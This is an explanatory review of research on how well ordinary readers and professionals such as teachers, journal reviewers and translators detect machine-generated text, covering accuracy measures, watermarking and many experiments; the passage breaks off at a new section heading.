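# How reliably people and experts can tell that a text was machine generated

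## What is being judged, and how is accuracy measured?

People often decide from the writing alone that a text was written by a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes new text in response to a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Teachers make this judgment about essays, editors about manuscripts and customers about books, and the person they accuse can lose a grade or a contract. Sometimes they also use a detector, software that scores how likely a text is to be machine generated, but many accusations rest on a reader's own impression of the prose. How much weight that impression deserves depends on how often readers are right. A US federal court would also consider this before admitting the impression as expert evidence, because the Daubert standard requires a reliable method.

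Some Amazon customers use their reviews to warn others that a book is AI-written, usually judging from the book alone. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of these reviews, treats it as an open question whether such customers recognise machine writing, mistake human writing for it, or do both.

### Generated, edited, or against the rules

"AI wrote this" can mean that a model produced the wording, that a model edited a person's wording, or that the named author broke a rule about using models. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence. A student who hands in ChatGPT's answer unchanged has submitted machine-generated text, but has broken no rule if the course allowed it. Another student breaks a rule if she works from a model's outline in a course that forbids asking for one, even if she writes every sentence herself.

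Strictly, machine-generated text is text whose wording a language model produced. If a person wrote the text and a model then edited it, the result is mixed text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes one writer who asks a model only to correct the grammar, another who rewrites every paragraph of a machine draft, and a third who works out the essay in a long exchange with the model, accepting some suggestions and rejecting others. Whether any of these essays counts as AI-written depends on whether the term requires that some machine wording survives, that most of the words came from a model, or that the first draft or the main argument did. For Schnell's own article, GPT-5.6 Pro proposed early structures and wrote portions of early drafts, and Schnell then rewrote most of the sections, so a reader who called it machine generated would be right under some of these definitions but not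 others.

Correctly judging that a passage resembles machine text does not establish that a person did anything wrong. Schnell describes how an accusation usually moves from that resemblance to the conclusions that a machine produced the passage, that this person used a machine, and that this person broke the rules. Each inference needs evidence that the text does not contain, and the last also requires knowing the rules.

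The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text so that software can identify it, but according to the European Commission, this requirement does not apply when a system only assists with standard editing.

### What a language model leaves in its text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it gives every candidate for the next token a probability, and a random draw picks among the likely ones. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" are likely next words and "sugary" is not, so the draw picks one of the first two. The program adds the chosen word and repeats the step.

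A model learns its word probabilities in training, so its slight biases toward certain words and constructions recur across the texts it writes for different people. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had models write magazine-style articles and found the name Emily or Sarah in 63% of those from GPT-4o and 70% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These names are a useful clue for a reader who knows the pattern, but they aren't proof, because articles written by people also contain them.

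Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 features of style in about 45,000 human and machine texts. The texts covered five kinds of writing, from Wikipedia pages to Reddit stories, and the machine texts came from eight openly available models. The machine texts had a more varied vocabulary, on average two standard deviations above the human mean, and spread their words more evenly. A simple statistical classifier using only these features was right more than 90% of the time for seven of the models and about 79% of the time for the eighth, the largest version of GPT-OSS. When models edited human texts, the differences largely disappeared. Vocabulary became only slightly more varied, and words were spread less evenly. Software measured these features, so the study does not show what readers would notice, but it gives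 a reason to expect that someone who is good at spotting generated prose could still miss edited prose.

Schnell explains why habits of this kind cannot add up to certainty. Imagine two lotteries over all possible essays, one for human writers and one for machines, where P_H(x) and P_A(x) are the chances that each lottery produces the essay x. Suppose a judge knows both lotteries perfectly and half of all essays come from each. The best she can do is name the likelier source every time, and she is then wrong whenever the less likely source was the true one. Her average error is

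½ · Σ min(P_H(x), P_A(x)),

with the sum running over all possible essays. The error is zero only if no essay that a person might write could also come from a machine. Any overlap leaves some errors that no amount of skill removes. The formula does not give the size of the overlap, which may be small for long texts and large for short conventional ones, and Schnell stresses that no single lottery of human writing exists. A schoolchild in an examination and a scientist writing in a second language draw from very different ones.

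Some models now add a watermark that readers cannot see. A secret key and the preceding words determine word choices that would otherwise be random, and whoever holds the key can later test whether the words fit. The EU's duty to mark generated text has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gave 2 December as the date for systems already on the market. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models that carry the mark worldwide, while OpenAI limits it by default to users in the EU. Only organisations approved by each company can use its text watermark detector. Rijo (2026) reports that OpenAI's test caught about 80% of passages of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, at a setting meant to flag 1% of unmarked text, and that detection drops to 17% after 25% of the words change. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude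 wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Unmarked text may also come from a model. A teacher or book reviewer who has only the text must therefore judge it by its style.

### Counting the errors

To measure how well people judge style, researchers need texts whose origin they know. In the following invented example, two judges each read the same 100 texts, 50 machine generated and 50 human written.

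| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated texts called machine generated | 49 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Human-written texts called machine generated | 19 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts in total | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of machine-generated texts that a judge correctly calls machine generated, which is 98% for Judge A and 62% for Judge B. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a judge wrongly calls machine generated, which is 38% for Judge A and 2% for Judge B. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, which is 80% for both. The base rate is the share of texts in the pool that are machine generated, which is 50%.

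These judges are equally accurate, so a study that reported only accuracy would not show the difference between them. Judge A accuses 19 people who did their own work, while Judge B accuses only one but misses 19 machine-generated texts. Which judge is better depends on the consequences of a verdict. If a verdict leads to a disciplinary hearing, the false positive rate matters most.

Real judges also differ in this way, though less starkly. Russell and colleagues tested five people who regularly use language models for writing or editing on five batches of 60 articles. One judged 95% of the articles correctly but mistook 10 of the 150 human-written ones for machine-generated. Another judged 96% correctly and made that mistake on only 2.

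### Leaning toward one answer

Judges A and B differ in response bias, a leaning toward one answer whatever the text. Judge A says "machine" at slight provocation, and Judge B wants a great deal of evidence first. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with people listening for faint signals in noise, separates this leaning from the ability to tell the two kinds of text apart. Researchers call that ability sensitivity and write it d′. They compute it from the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR):

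d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ · [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2.05. The criterion c measures a judge's leaning, which is toward "machine" if c is negative and toward "human" if it is positive. Both invented judges have a d′ of about 2.4, so they are equally good at telling the texts apart, but Judge A's criterion is about −0.9 and Judge B's is about +0.9.

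A judge's leaning can change while sensitivity stays the same, for instance when the judge is told how common machine texts are. *Represented but misread* (2026) used language models as judges and stated in the prompt that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts came from AI, which should shift only the leaning. The odds that a random text is machine generated are 1 to 4 when 20% are machine texts and 4 to 1 when 80% are, so an ideal judge's odds for every text should rise sixteenfold between the two prompts. A teacher who hears that "everyone is using ChatGPT" receives a cruder version of this information, without a number she could check.

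Tiredness may also affect accuracy. In the experiment in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants judged the source and authenticity of a series of news items. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items but fell after about 30, as they increasingly defaulted to answering "fake". Judging a text fake is different from judging it machine generated, so the finding applies here only by analogy, but someone marking many essays might also start to default to one answer.

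Two judges in the study by Russell and colleagues erred in opposite directions on the last batch, where the machine articles came from a model with detailed instructions to avoid the usual signs of machine writing. One judge caught none of the 30 machine articles and mislabelled one human article as machine-generated. This judge had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and the model now used both. The other judge caught 27 of the 30 but mislabelled seven human articles, compared with three in the four earlier batches combined. The human articles came from the same kinds of publication as before, so the most likely explanation is that the harder machine texts made this judge more suspicious of every article.

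### The usual experiment and a real accusation

The typical study derives from the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with unseen partners and tries to tell the machine from the human. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave each participant five passages, some by people and some by a model, and asked them to rate each one on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Many later studies ask for a single binary answer per text and use equal numbers of each kind, so that guessing yields 50% accuracy. Russell and colleagues also used this design, pairing 30 human articles in each batch with 30 machine articles that had the same titles and subtitles, so that the topic could not reveal the source. The judges read the articles in random order and did not know about the pairing.

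A binary question forces judges to answer even when they have no idea, whereas readers outside the laboratory can say nothing. An unsure judge's answer then depends on whether she leans toward "human" or "machine". *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) avoided this problem by offering a "not sure" option.

An even split between human and machine texts is convenient for measurement, but it is arbitrary and may not match the mix found in practice. Suppose only 10 of the 100 texts in the invented example were machine generated, and both judges kept their error rates. Judge A would now be right about 66 times in 100 and Judge B about 94 times, and Judge A would falsely accuse about 34 writers. Accuracy therefore depends on both the judge and the mix of texts, whereas the true and false positive rates also apply to other mixes,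 provided that the texts are of a similar kind and the judge's leaning toward one answer does not change. The share of machine texts, called the base rate, also affects how likely an accusation is to be correct, and usually nobody knows it for a class of students or a publisher's inbox.

These studies rarely include mixed texts. They compare human-written articles with fully generated ones, though some of the human articles may have had help from a model without the researchers knowing. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that their human articles, taken from American newspapers and magazines, might include some AI edits. In real disputes, the author often admits to using a model for grammar or phrasing but denies using it for anything else. An error rate for fully generated articles does not cover that case, and the findings of Shan and colleagues suggest that judges would do worse on it.

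Judges in experiments also know nothing about the writer. A teacher has read the student's earlier work and can ask to see drafts, or ask why the student chose a particular example. Schnell compares this with Turing's interrogator, who could choose each question based on the last answer, whereas a judge given only a finished essay can't ask anything. In principle, being able to ask questions never leaves an ideal judge worse off. Actual judges are less dependable, and a teacher who expects little of a student may take a good essay as proof of cheating. As Schnell notes, performance under questioning also depends on time pressure and verbal fluency, so a student who stumbles when defending an essay may still have written all of it.

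## How accurate are ordinary readers?

Most people who suspect that a text was machine generated have no training in spotting such text, and in experiments untrained readers do little better than chance. On tests where guessing would be right 50% of the time, their average accuracy is usually between 45 and 66%, though individual ability varies widely.

### The first experiments

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, tested how well people could recognise passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Online crowd workers judged a passage after seeing 16 tokens, then again each time the length was doubled, up to 192 tokens. At full length they were right about half the time. University students who had first discussed ten examples as a group were right 71.4% of the time, and the best of them at least 85%.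 *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* compared GPT-2 with its much larger successor, GPT-3. Its 780 crowd workers read stories, news or recipes of about 100 words, and were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 but 49.9% with GPT-3. In the GPT-3 test, about two thirds of their answers were "human". The published figures imply that they called a little over a third of GPT-3's passages machine generated, and about the same share of the human ones.

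In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) had students from an artificial intelligence course play a game. The students read ten-sentence passages one sentence at a time and tried to stop at the first machine-written sentence. Most of the passages began with a person's words and switched to a model's at some point. Over 21,646 rounds, the students picked exactly the right sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They averaged 2.08 out of five points a round, compared with 1.31 for guessing, though some players averaged more than 3.8. Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the early percentages are a poor guide to how well readers do now.

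### Ten genres, and the news

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, covered a much wider range of writing. They collected 9,164 judgments from 214 people on 500 texts in 10 genres, half by people and half by language models, and analysed the 7,943 that passed a quality check. Readers were right about 59% of the time and leaned slightly toward answering "human".

When half the texts are machine generated, 59% accuracy means that the true positive rate is 18 percentage points above the false positive rate. Readers who favored neither answer would have rates of 59% and 41%, and a slight lean toward answering "human" lowers both. These readers therefore probably called between a third and two fifths of the human texts machine generated. Their d′, which measures how well a judge tells the two kinds of text apart, would be about 0.46, compared with 2.4 for the invented Judges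 A and B.

Accuracy also depended on which model had produced the text and on the genre, with readers doing better on structured and factual formats than on more complex genres. Readers could select reasons for each verdict, but doing so hardly affected their accuracy. They tended to associate monotony and a lack of coherence with machines. After statistical correction, none of the linguistic features that Kalashnikova and colleagues measured had a robust effect on the verdicts. Practice during the experiment raised accuracy by a negligible 0.1 to 0.2%. Readers' personal characteristics other than age made a difference. Two detectors reached 88% on the same collection.

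The results of the news experiment in *Can Humans Tell?* appear more discouraging. In 2,318 judgments, 1,054 participants rated news fragments on a slider from 0 (certainly machine) to 100 (certainly human). The machine fragments came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three smaller openly available models. Average ratings of human and machine fragments were almost identical, 0.04 standard deviations apart, and the average for each model lay between 44 and 55. The paper concludes that people cannot tell the two kinds of text apart.

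The data don't support so strong a conclusion. About 98% of the fragments were machine generated, so if readers saw fragments in that proportion, only around 46 judgments were of human writing. That is too few to reveal a modest difference or to estimate a false positive rate. The reported numbers also conflict, because the paper's minimum of five fragments per participant would make more than 5,000 judgments. The experiment does suggest that readers, on average, rate machine-generated news about midway between human and machine, whether it comes from GPT-4o or a model with 7 billion parameters. People who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35), but because nearly all the text was machine generated, a reader who suspected everything would also have scored well.

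### Japanese comments and Czech passages

In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report how often readers suspected a human writer. They gave 403 Japanese adults eight short public comments on government policy, seven written by different models and one by a person. Readers answered on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant they could not say.

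| Source of the comment | Called machine generated | Undecided | Called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 56.8% | 11.7% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 55.8% | 13.9% | 30.3% |
| Perplexity | 52.9% | 12.4% | 34.7% |
| **A person** | **47.9%** | **6.9%** | **45.2%** |
| GPT-4o | 42.7% | 12.9% | 44.4% |
| Gemini | 41.9% | 14.1% | 43.9% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 33.3% | 11.7% | 55.1% |
| o1 | 25.6% | 15.1% | 59.3% |

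Across the seven machine comments, readers answered "machine generated" 44% of the time, slightly less often than for the human comment. With only one comment from each source, an odd phrase or an unusual opinion could account for much of the spread, and a false positive rate based on one human text may not hold for others. The wording did contain evidence of authorship, since a statistical classifier that counted function words, sequences of parts of speech and phrase patterns was right on 99.8% of the 450 comments from which the eight came. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, later sorted 390 of the same readers by how they explained their verdicts. Those who looked for higher-order patterns in the writing did somewhat better than those who relied on intuition or phrasing, but they too stayed near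 chance.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, made the task easier by letting 254 Czech speakers compare two passages side by side, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Each passage was about 100 words long, and both continued the same original text. Participants who received no feedback picked the human passage 55.4% of the time. By the standard formulas of signal detection theory, the same ability would yield only about 54% accuracy on single texts. These participants were also less accurate the more confident they felt. When they chose the highest confidence level, they were wrong more than half the time.

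### Poems, reviews and posts

Results for other kinds of writing are mostly similar. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an experiment in which readers of poetry were right 46.6% of the time and rated the machine poems higher for rhythm and beauty. It also cites one in which readers of self-presentations, such as online profiles, were right 50 to 52% of the time. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) describes a test with stories of personal experience. ChatGPT-3.5 used a less varied vocabulary than the human writers and ChatGPT-4 a more varied one, yet readers could not reliably tell either model's stories from those written by people.

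*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026, some of them on images or voices. In one, 151 online consumers were right 53.2% of the time when judging whether restaurant reviews were machine generated. In another, 80 people were right in about half of their 800 judgments of such reviews. A study of 565 people who tried to tell bots from humans on social media also found accuracy at about chance. Accuracy was higher, at 66%, among 576 readers of Hungarian narrative texts.

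Only 2 of the 24 estimates for text in the review were clearly above 50%, but readers in the other 22 cases may still have done better than chance. Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of readers, not judgments, so a small study could not meet this standard even if its readers did well. For instance, two poetry critics both identified the machine poem, but their result did not count as clearly above chance. Many of the studies tested professionals instead of ordinary readers. Ramos considered the studies too different to combine into one average.

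Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined results from 56 papers on AI-made media intended to look real. An earlier version of the analysis was titled *As good as chance*. The researchers gathered the 56 papers in June and October 2024, before most of the experiments on GPT-4o and later models.

### Why the results differ

Longer texts give readers more evidence, and in the experiment by Ippolito and colleagues, accuracy rose with every doubling of passage length. On the shortest excerpts, most mistakes were machine texts taken for human ones, but on longer excerpts readers mistook human texts for machine texts almost as often as the reverse. Someone reading a long essay may therefore be more accurate than someone reading a short review and still wrongly accuse more human writers. The Japanese comments were the shortest texts that Zaitsu and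 colleagues had, which may have made the readers' task unusually hard.

Genre matters partly because it determines which mistakes a reader can check for. Dugan and colleagues found that players detected machine-generated text more easily in recipes than in stories or news, since they could compare each step with the ingredients and notice, for example, eggs being cracked after they had been whisked. Players gave a failure of common sense as their reason for 26% of recipes, compared with 10% of news articles and stories. Current models make such mistakes less often, so this advantage has probably shrunk. Genre effects also vary between studies. According to Zaitsu and colleagues, a study by Chein and colleagues found that readers correctly judged 78% of social media comments but only 57% of news, while Ramos's review reports that readers performed at chance on social media posts.

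The way a model picks its words also affects what readers notice. Ippolito and colleagues had GPT-2 choose each token either from the 40 most likely candidates or from a much wider range. The students were right about 64% of the time on passages from the narrow range and 71 to 77% on the others, while the strongest detector did best on the narrow range. A model that keeps to likely words makes fewer of the strange choices that readers notice, but it also overuses common words, which software can count. Instructions to the model matter for similar reasons. Milička and colleagues asked GPT-4o to continue a passage in the same manner and style, whereas Zaitsu and colleagues gave their models little more than a title and a role, such as a businessperson.

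Results also depend on readers' effort and expectations. Dugan and colleagues gave one group of students course credit for taking part and another group credit in proportion to their scores. Only the second group improved with practice, but it had also received a detailed guide to spotting machine text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the incentive from that of the guide. Crowd workers earn the same for a quick guess as for a careful reading, and careless answers move the average toward 50%. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the Japanese result, because Zaitsu and colleagues kept only 403 of 1,103 respondents after removing anyone who finished in under three minutes or ignored a test instruction.

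Researchers also warn readers in experiments that some texts come from machines. Ramos's review includes a small study of 21 women who exchanged messages with a partner. Those who knew beforehand that the partner might be a chatbot were right in 85% of cases, compared with 52% for those who did not know. A customer reading a restaurant review gets no such warning, so people may notice less machine text in daily life than in the laboratory.

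Finally, studies recruit different kinds of people. In the study by Russell and colleagues, people who rarely or never used language models judged poorly. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) looked for the upper limit of human accuracy, and its 19 annotators averaged 87.6%.

### Have newer models made the task harder?

Up to GPT-3, text from larger models was clearly harder for ordinary readers to detect. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a test in which about 80 Americans per model judged news articles of around 200 words. Their accuracy fell toward chance as the models grew. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* found that accuracy also fell between GPT-2 and GPT-3 when the instructions and types of text were identical. The drop was largest for stories, from 62% to 48%. Dugan and colleagues also found that players did worse on stories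 from the larger of two versions of GPT-2.

Evidence for the years since then is much weaker. In the Japanese experiment, readers were more likely to mistake the comment from o1 for human writing than the one from GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, and they were more confident in their judgments of it. But the comparison used only one comment from each model, and when Zaitsu and colleagues measured the style of 50 comments from each, o1 was no closer to human writing overall than GPT-4o. *Can Humans Tell?* found no significant difference among its six models, although they varied greatly in size and ability.

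Accuracy can fall below 50% only if readers find machine writing more human than human writing, as they did with the poems. Readers scored 59% in *TURING*, compared with 49.9% for GPT-3 five years earlier. The two studies used different texts and readers, so the difference does not show that people have improved, but it also does not support the idea that accuracy falls with each new model. To settle the question, a study would need to give the same readers many texts from both old and new models, using the same genres and prompts. The Japanese, Czech and news experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they cannot show how ordinary readers would do with the models of 2026.

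## Do teachers, reviewers, linguists and translators do better?

Professionals such as teachers, journal reviewers and translators have to judge suspicious texts more often than other people do. In experiments, several groups of them did no better than ordinary readers, and some did no better than guessing. University lecturers did somewhat better, with about 65% accuracy on single texts.

### Teachers and lecturers

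Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, asked 89 trainee teachers at a German university to judge whether a student or ChatGPT had written each of four English essays on the same question. School students in Germany and Switzerland had written two of them, one weak and one good. ChatGPT had also written a weak one and a good one, using the official descriptions of a low and a high score on the TOEFL, an English test for foreign learners. The trainees recognised 45.1% of the ChatGPT essays and wrongly called 46.3% of the student essays machine generated, about what guessing would produce. Their average confidence was 77%.

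The researchers then tested 200 experienced teachers, mostly from Britain and North America. They used the same two ChatGPT essays but drew the student essays at random from a large collection. These teachers recognised only 37.8% of the ChatGPT essays, but they also mislabelled fewer student essays, 27.0%. They were right about 55% of the time and felt about 80% confident. Their suspicions depended heavily on how good the essay was:

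| | ChatGPT essays called machine generated | Student essays called machine generated |
|---|---|---|
| Weak essays | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Good essays | 64.5% | 37.0% |

The experienced teachers were somewhat able to tell whether a good essay came from a student or ChatGPT, but they wrongly suspected more than a third of the good student essays. They rarely suspected a weak essay, so a student who asked ChatGPT for one would usually have escaped notice. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that teachers may not realise that a model can write badly on request.

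The difference between the two groups can't be attributed to experience alone. The trainees knew that half the essays came from a machine, whereas the experienced teachers knew only that some did, and the two groups read different student essays. Both true positive rates are also based on the same two ChatGPT essays, written in the first half of 2023 or earlier.

Experts did better when they could compare two longer texts directly. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, Doru, Maier and colleagues (2025) gave 22 medical and 13 humanities experts pairs of complete German term papers. A medical student had written one paper in each pair, and ChatGPT 3.5 had generated the other from the same title and outline. The experts had a week to decide and correctly identified the ChatGPT paper in 48 of 69 decisions, or 70%. In the other 30%, they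 wrongly judged the student's paper to be the machine's. Doru and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Waltzer and colleagues, in which 140 college instructors compared English essays from a psychology programme and were also right 70% of the time.

A lecturer marking an essay usually has no second version to compare it with. Pairs are easier to judge, and 70% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 64% on single texts. *DEDICAITE*, a larger experiment meant to check the 70% figure, found accuracy very close to 64%. Its 295 university teachers, from all faculties, each judged one academic text by a student or by ChatGPT-4.0. They recognised 58% of the machine texts and mistook 28% of the student texts for machine writing. Teachers given detailed instructions on linguistic signs of authorship were right 66% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the others, a difference that could easily be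 chance. The instructions did seem to help teachers outside the humanities, who reached 75% accuracy with them and 59% without, but this subgroup result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Fiedler and Döpke (2025) gave 63 lecturers excerpts from German theses. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how readers judge research summaries, both the lecturers and AI detectors did only slightly better than chance, and professional-level machine text was especially hard to classify.

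All these lecturers knew they were looking for machine writing, but Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading tested markers who didn't. They submitted basic AI-generated work under the names of invented students, and EdTech Chronicle reports that 94% of it went undetected. Some markers may have had doubts they didn't report, so this figure doesn't measure how well they could have done if asked. But the test was closer to ordinary marking than any of the experiments above, and it suggests that lecturers catch far less machine writing than their 58% true positive rate in *DEDICAITE* implies.

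### Reviewers of research abstracts

*Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?* (Casal and Kessler, 2023) tested 72 reviewers from the editorial boards of leading applied linguistics journals. Each reviewer judged four abstracts from a pool of eight, four from published articles and four that GPT-4 had written about the same articles. The reviewers chose among seven answers, from "definitely AI" through "not sure" to "definitely human".

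In Casal and Kessler's study, the 72 linguists gave the right answer 38.9% of the time, recognising 33.7% of the machine abstracts and 44.1% of the human ones. None of them got all four abstracts right, and nine got none right. In *AI vs. Human Writing*, a press report on the study, Dudley wrote that experts were fooled almost 62% of the time. That overstates the errors, because Casal and Kessler counted "not sure" as a wrong answer. If a little over a fifth of the answers were "not sure", the linguists were right about half the time when they did choose between human and machine. Someone picking at random among the seven possible answers would have scored 43%. The result is therefore consistent with guessing, but it does not show that the linguists did worse than guessing. Because "not sure" counted as wrong, the share of human abstracts they mistook for machine writing could be anything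 up to 56%.

Casal and Kessler interviewed seven of the reviewers about the reasons for their judgments. Most attributed whatever they admired in an abstract to a human author and its faults to a machine.

| Reason | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The text flows and holds together, or fails to | 2 of 9 |
| The details are specific or vague | 2 of 7 |
| The text has a familiar or personal voice | 1 of 5 |
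| Individual sentences are well or badly written | 3 of 5 |

One reviewer said of an abstract written by GPT-4 that "this author's style is coming through". These counts are too small to rank the reasons, but specific detail was a poor clue because the researchers had ChatGPT summarise each part of the full article before it wrote the abstract, which gave it the same details to draw on as the human author.

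Other tests of reviewers have given mixed results. *LLM or Human?*, a survey of peer reviewers in human-computer interaction by Hadan and colleagues, found that they did not do significantly better than chance at judging who had written an abstract. In an earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, which Fleckenstein and colleagues cite, reviewers recognised 68% of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts and mislabelled 14% of the originals as machine generated. Gao and colleagues posted their paper in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, so they tested a very early version.

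### Translators

Translators examine wording more closely than most readers, and Farrell has tested them twice. In his earlier experiment, 23 postgraduate translation students in Milan received some training in common signs of machine writing, then judged excerpts from seven Italian stories, one by a person and six by ChatGPT. Only two students did notably well. Farrell puts the probability of at least two students doing this well by guessing at about 10%. He considers that low, but chance remains a real possibility. The students found most of the signs they had been taught to look for in both the human story and the machine ones.

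Farrell therefore left out the training when he tested professionals for *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?* (2026). In December 2024, 69 translators read three complete stories on paper, each about 1,300 to 1,800 words long, and scored each from 0 (human) to 10 (machine). They knew that any number of the stories, including none, might be machine generated. Alberto Moravia published one of them in 1954. ChatGPT-4o wrote the other two, which Farrell chose because the students had most often mistaken them for human work.

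Of the 68 translators who scored all three stories, 11 clearly separated Moravia's from the others and judged all three correctly. Nine separated it just as clearly but got all three wrong, taking Moravia's story for the machine-generated one. If the translators had been guessing in the way Farrell assumes, about six would be expected in each group. He calculates that 11 or more would guess correctly only 2.45% of the time and concludes that these 11 used analytical skill. But if the translators took it for granted that at least one story was human, that figure rises to about 13%.

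The scores of the whole group are less encouraging. If scores of 7 or more count as "machine", Farrell's tables show that the translators recognised 41% of the machine stories and mislabelled Moravia's 40% of the time. They could hardly tell which was which, even though 20 people, more than guessing would predict, saw a sharp difference between Moravia and ChatGPT. They disagreed about how to interpret that difference. Moravia used words such as *grassazione* (armed robbery) and *paltò* (coat), which some translators took for literary skill and others for a machine's mistakes. He also used some irregular grammar, probably to suit his characters, and several translators took this as a sign of a machine.

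Farrell suggests that the nine who had it backwards may have preferred the machine stories. An experiment in *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) makes this plausible. Readers saw a human and a machine translation of the same passage, and in 28 of 30 comparisons they said the version they liked better was the human one. They correctly identified the machine translation in 17 of the 30.

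Professional knowledge was of some use. Several translators noticed traces of English in ChatGPT's Italian, such as "his desk" where an Italian would more naturally leave out the possessive. But Farrell warns that machine translations and poor human ones have the same fault. Only two translators noticed an inconsistency in one of ChatGPT's stories, where a character knocks on a door and a doorbell rings.

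### Weighing the results

These experiments are easier to compare using d′, a measure of how well judges tell two kinds of text apart. The values below are calculated from the published rates, with an adjustment for the easier paired format used by Doru and colleagues.

| Judges | Texts | Machine texts recognised | Human texts mislabelled | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers (Gao and colleagues) | Scientific abstracts, early ChatGPT | 68% | 14% | 1.5 |
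| 295 university teachers (*DEDICAITE*) | Academic texts, ChatGPT-4.0 | 58% | 28% | 0.8 |
| 35 medical and humanities experts (Doru and colleagues) | Pairs of term papers, ChatGPT 3.5 | 70% | 30% | 0.7 |
| 200 experienced teachers (Fleckenstein and colleagues) | School essays, ChatGPT | 38% | 27% | 0.3 |
| 89 trainee teachers (Fleckenstein and colleagues) | School essays, ChatGPT | 45% | 46% | 0.0 |
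| 68 professional translators (Farrell) | Complete stories, ChatGPT-4o | 41% | 40% | 0.0 |

The ordinary readers tested by Kalashnikova and colleagues would have a d′ of about 0.5, in the middle of this range.

When a study uses only a few texts, one unusual text could decide the outcome, however many judges there are. Fleckenstein and colleagues had 289 judges but only two machine essays, and Farrell had 68 judges and two machine stories. Doru and colleagues had only 35 judges but used 18 pairs of papers, so their result depends less on any single text. Their study is still small, and the true figure for such experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 80%.

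Text length alone does not explain much of the difference in results. Doru's experts did well on complete term papers, but Farrell's translators did badly on complete stories. The model does not explain much either, since lecturers did about equally well with ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT-4.0. The instructions given to the model may matter more. Doru and colleagues asked ChatGPT for one section at a time and joined the results into a paper, which may have produced some of the repetition that helped the experts recognise it. Casal and Kessler gave the model the whole article, Fleckenstein and colleagues specified the quality they wanted, and Farrell picked the stories that had already fooled the most students. Judges may do reasonably well when a student makes a simple request and much worse when the student puts in more effort, but nobody in these experiments compared the two directly.

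As in the studies of ordinary readers, all the models are from 2024 or earlier.

### Does skill in writing or in a subject help?

Knowing the subject made no measurable difference in the study by Doru and colleagues, where experts were right in 68% of decisions on more familiar topics and 72% on less familiar ones. Medical experts were right 72% of the time and humanities experts 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only three of the 187 reasons the experts gave concerned errors of content, and all three came from medical experts. Both groups relied on style, mentioning repetition, redundancy and the lack of a common thread. In *DEDICAITE*, only 11% of the teachers knew the topic of their text well.

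Skill with language did not reliably help either. Farrell found no association between accuracy and the translators' age, education or years of experience, though 11 of the 68 did not fill in the questionnaire about their background. The linguists did no better than the lecturers from other fields.

One possible reason is that professional training teaches people to recognise good work, but whether good work suggests a human or a machine depends on whom the judge has in mind as the writer. Teachers became suspicious of learners' essays when the English was good, while reviewers became suspicious of their peers' work when it was bad. Each group compared the text with what it expected from people in its own field, and neither comparison will identify a model that can write at either level.

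Experience with language models may help people recognize machine-generated text more than experience with writing does. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes two experiments in which 905 participants each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to identify the human author. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Participants familiar with fiction did no better, but those who had experience with AI systems did. Doru and colleagues found no clear advantage for experts who had used ChatGPT, but only 7 of their 35 experts had more than a little experience with it when the study ran in mid-2023.

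## Are some people reliably accurate, and can others learn it?

A few people do far better than the readers and professionals described so far. Russell and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. The majority vote of their five judges, who all frequently use language models for writing or editing, was right on 299 of 300 articles. The researchers chose these five for their high scores, so the result is weaker evidence about frequent users in general.

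### Five experiments with frequent users

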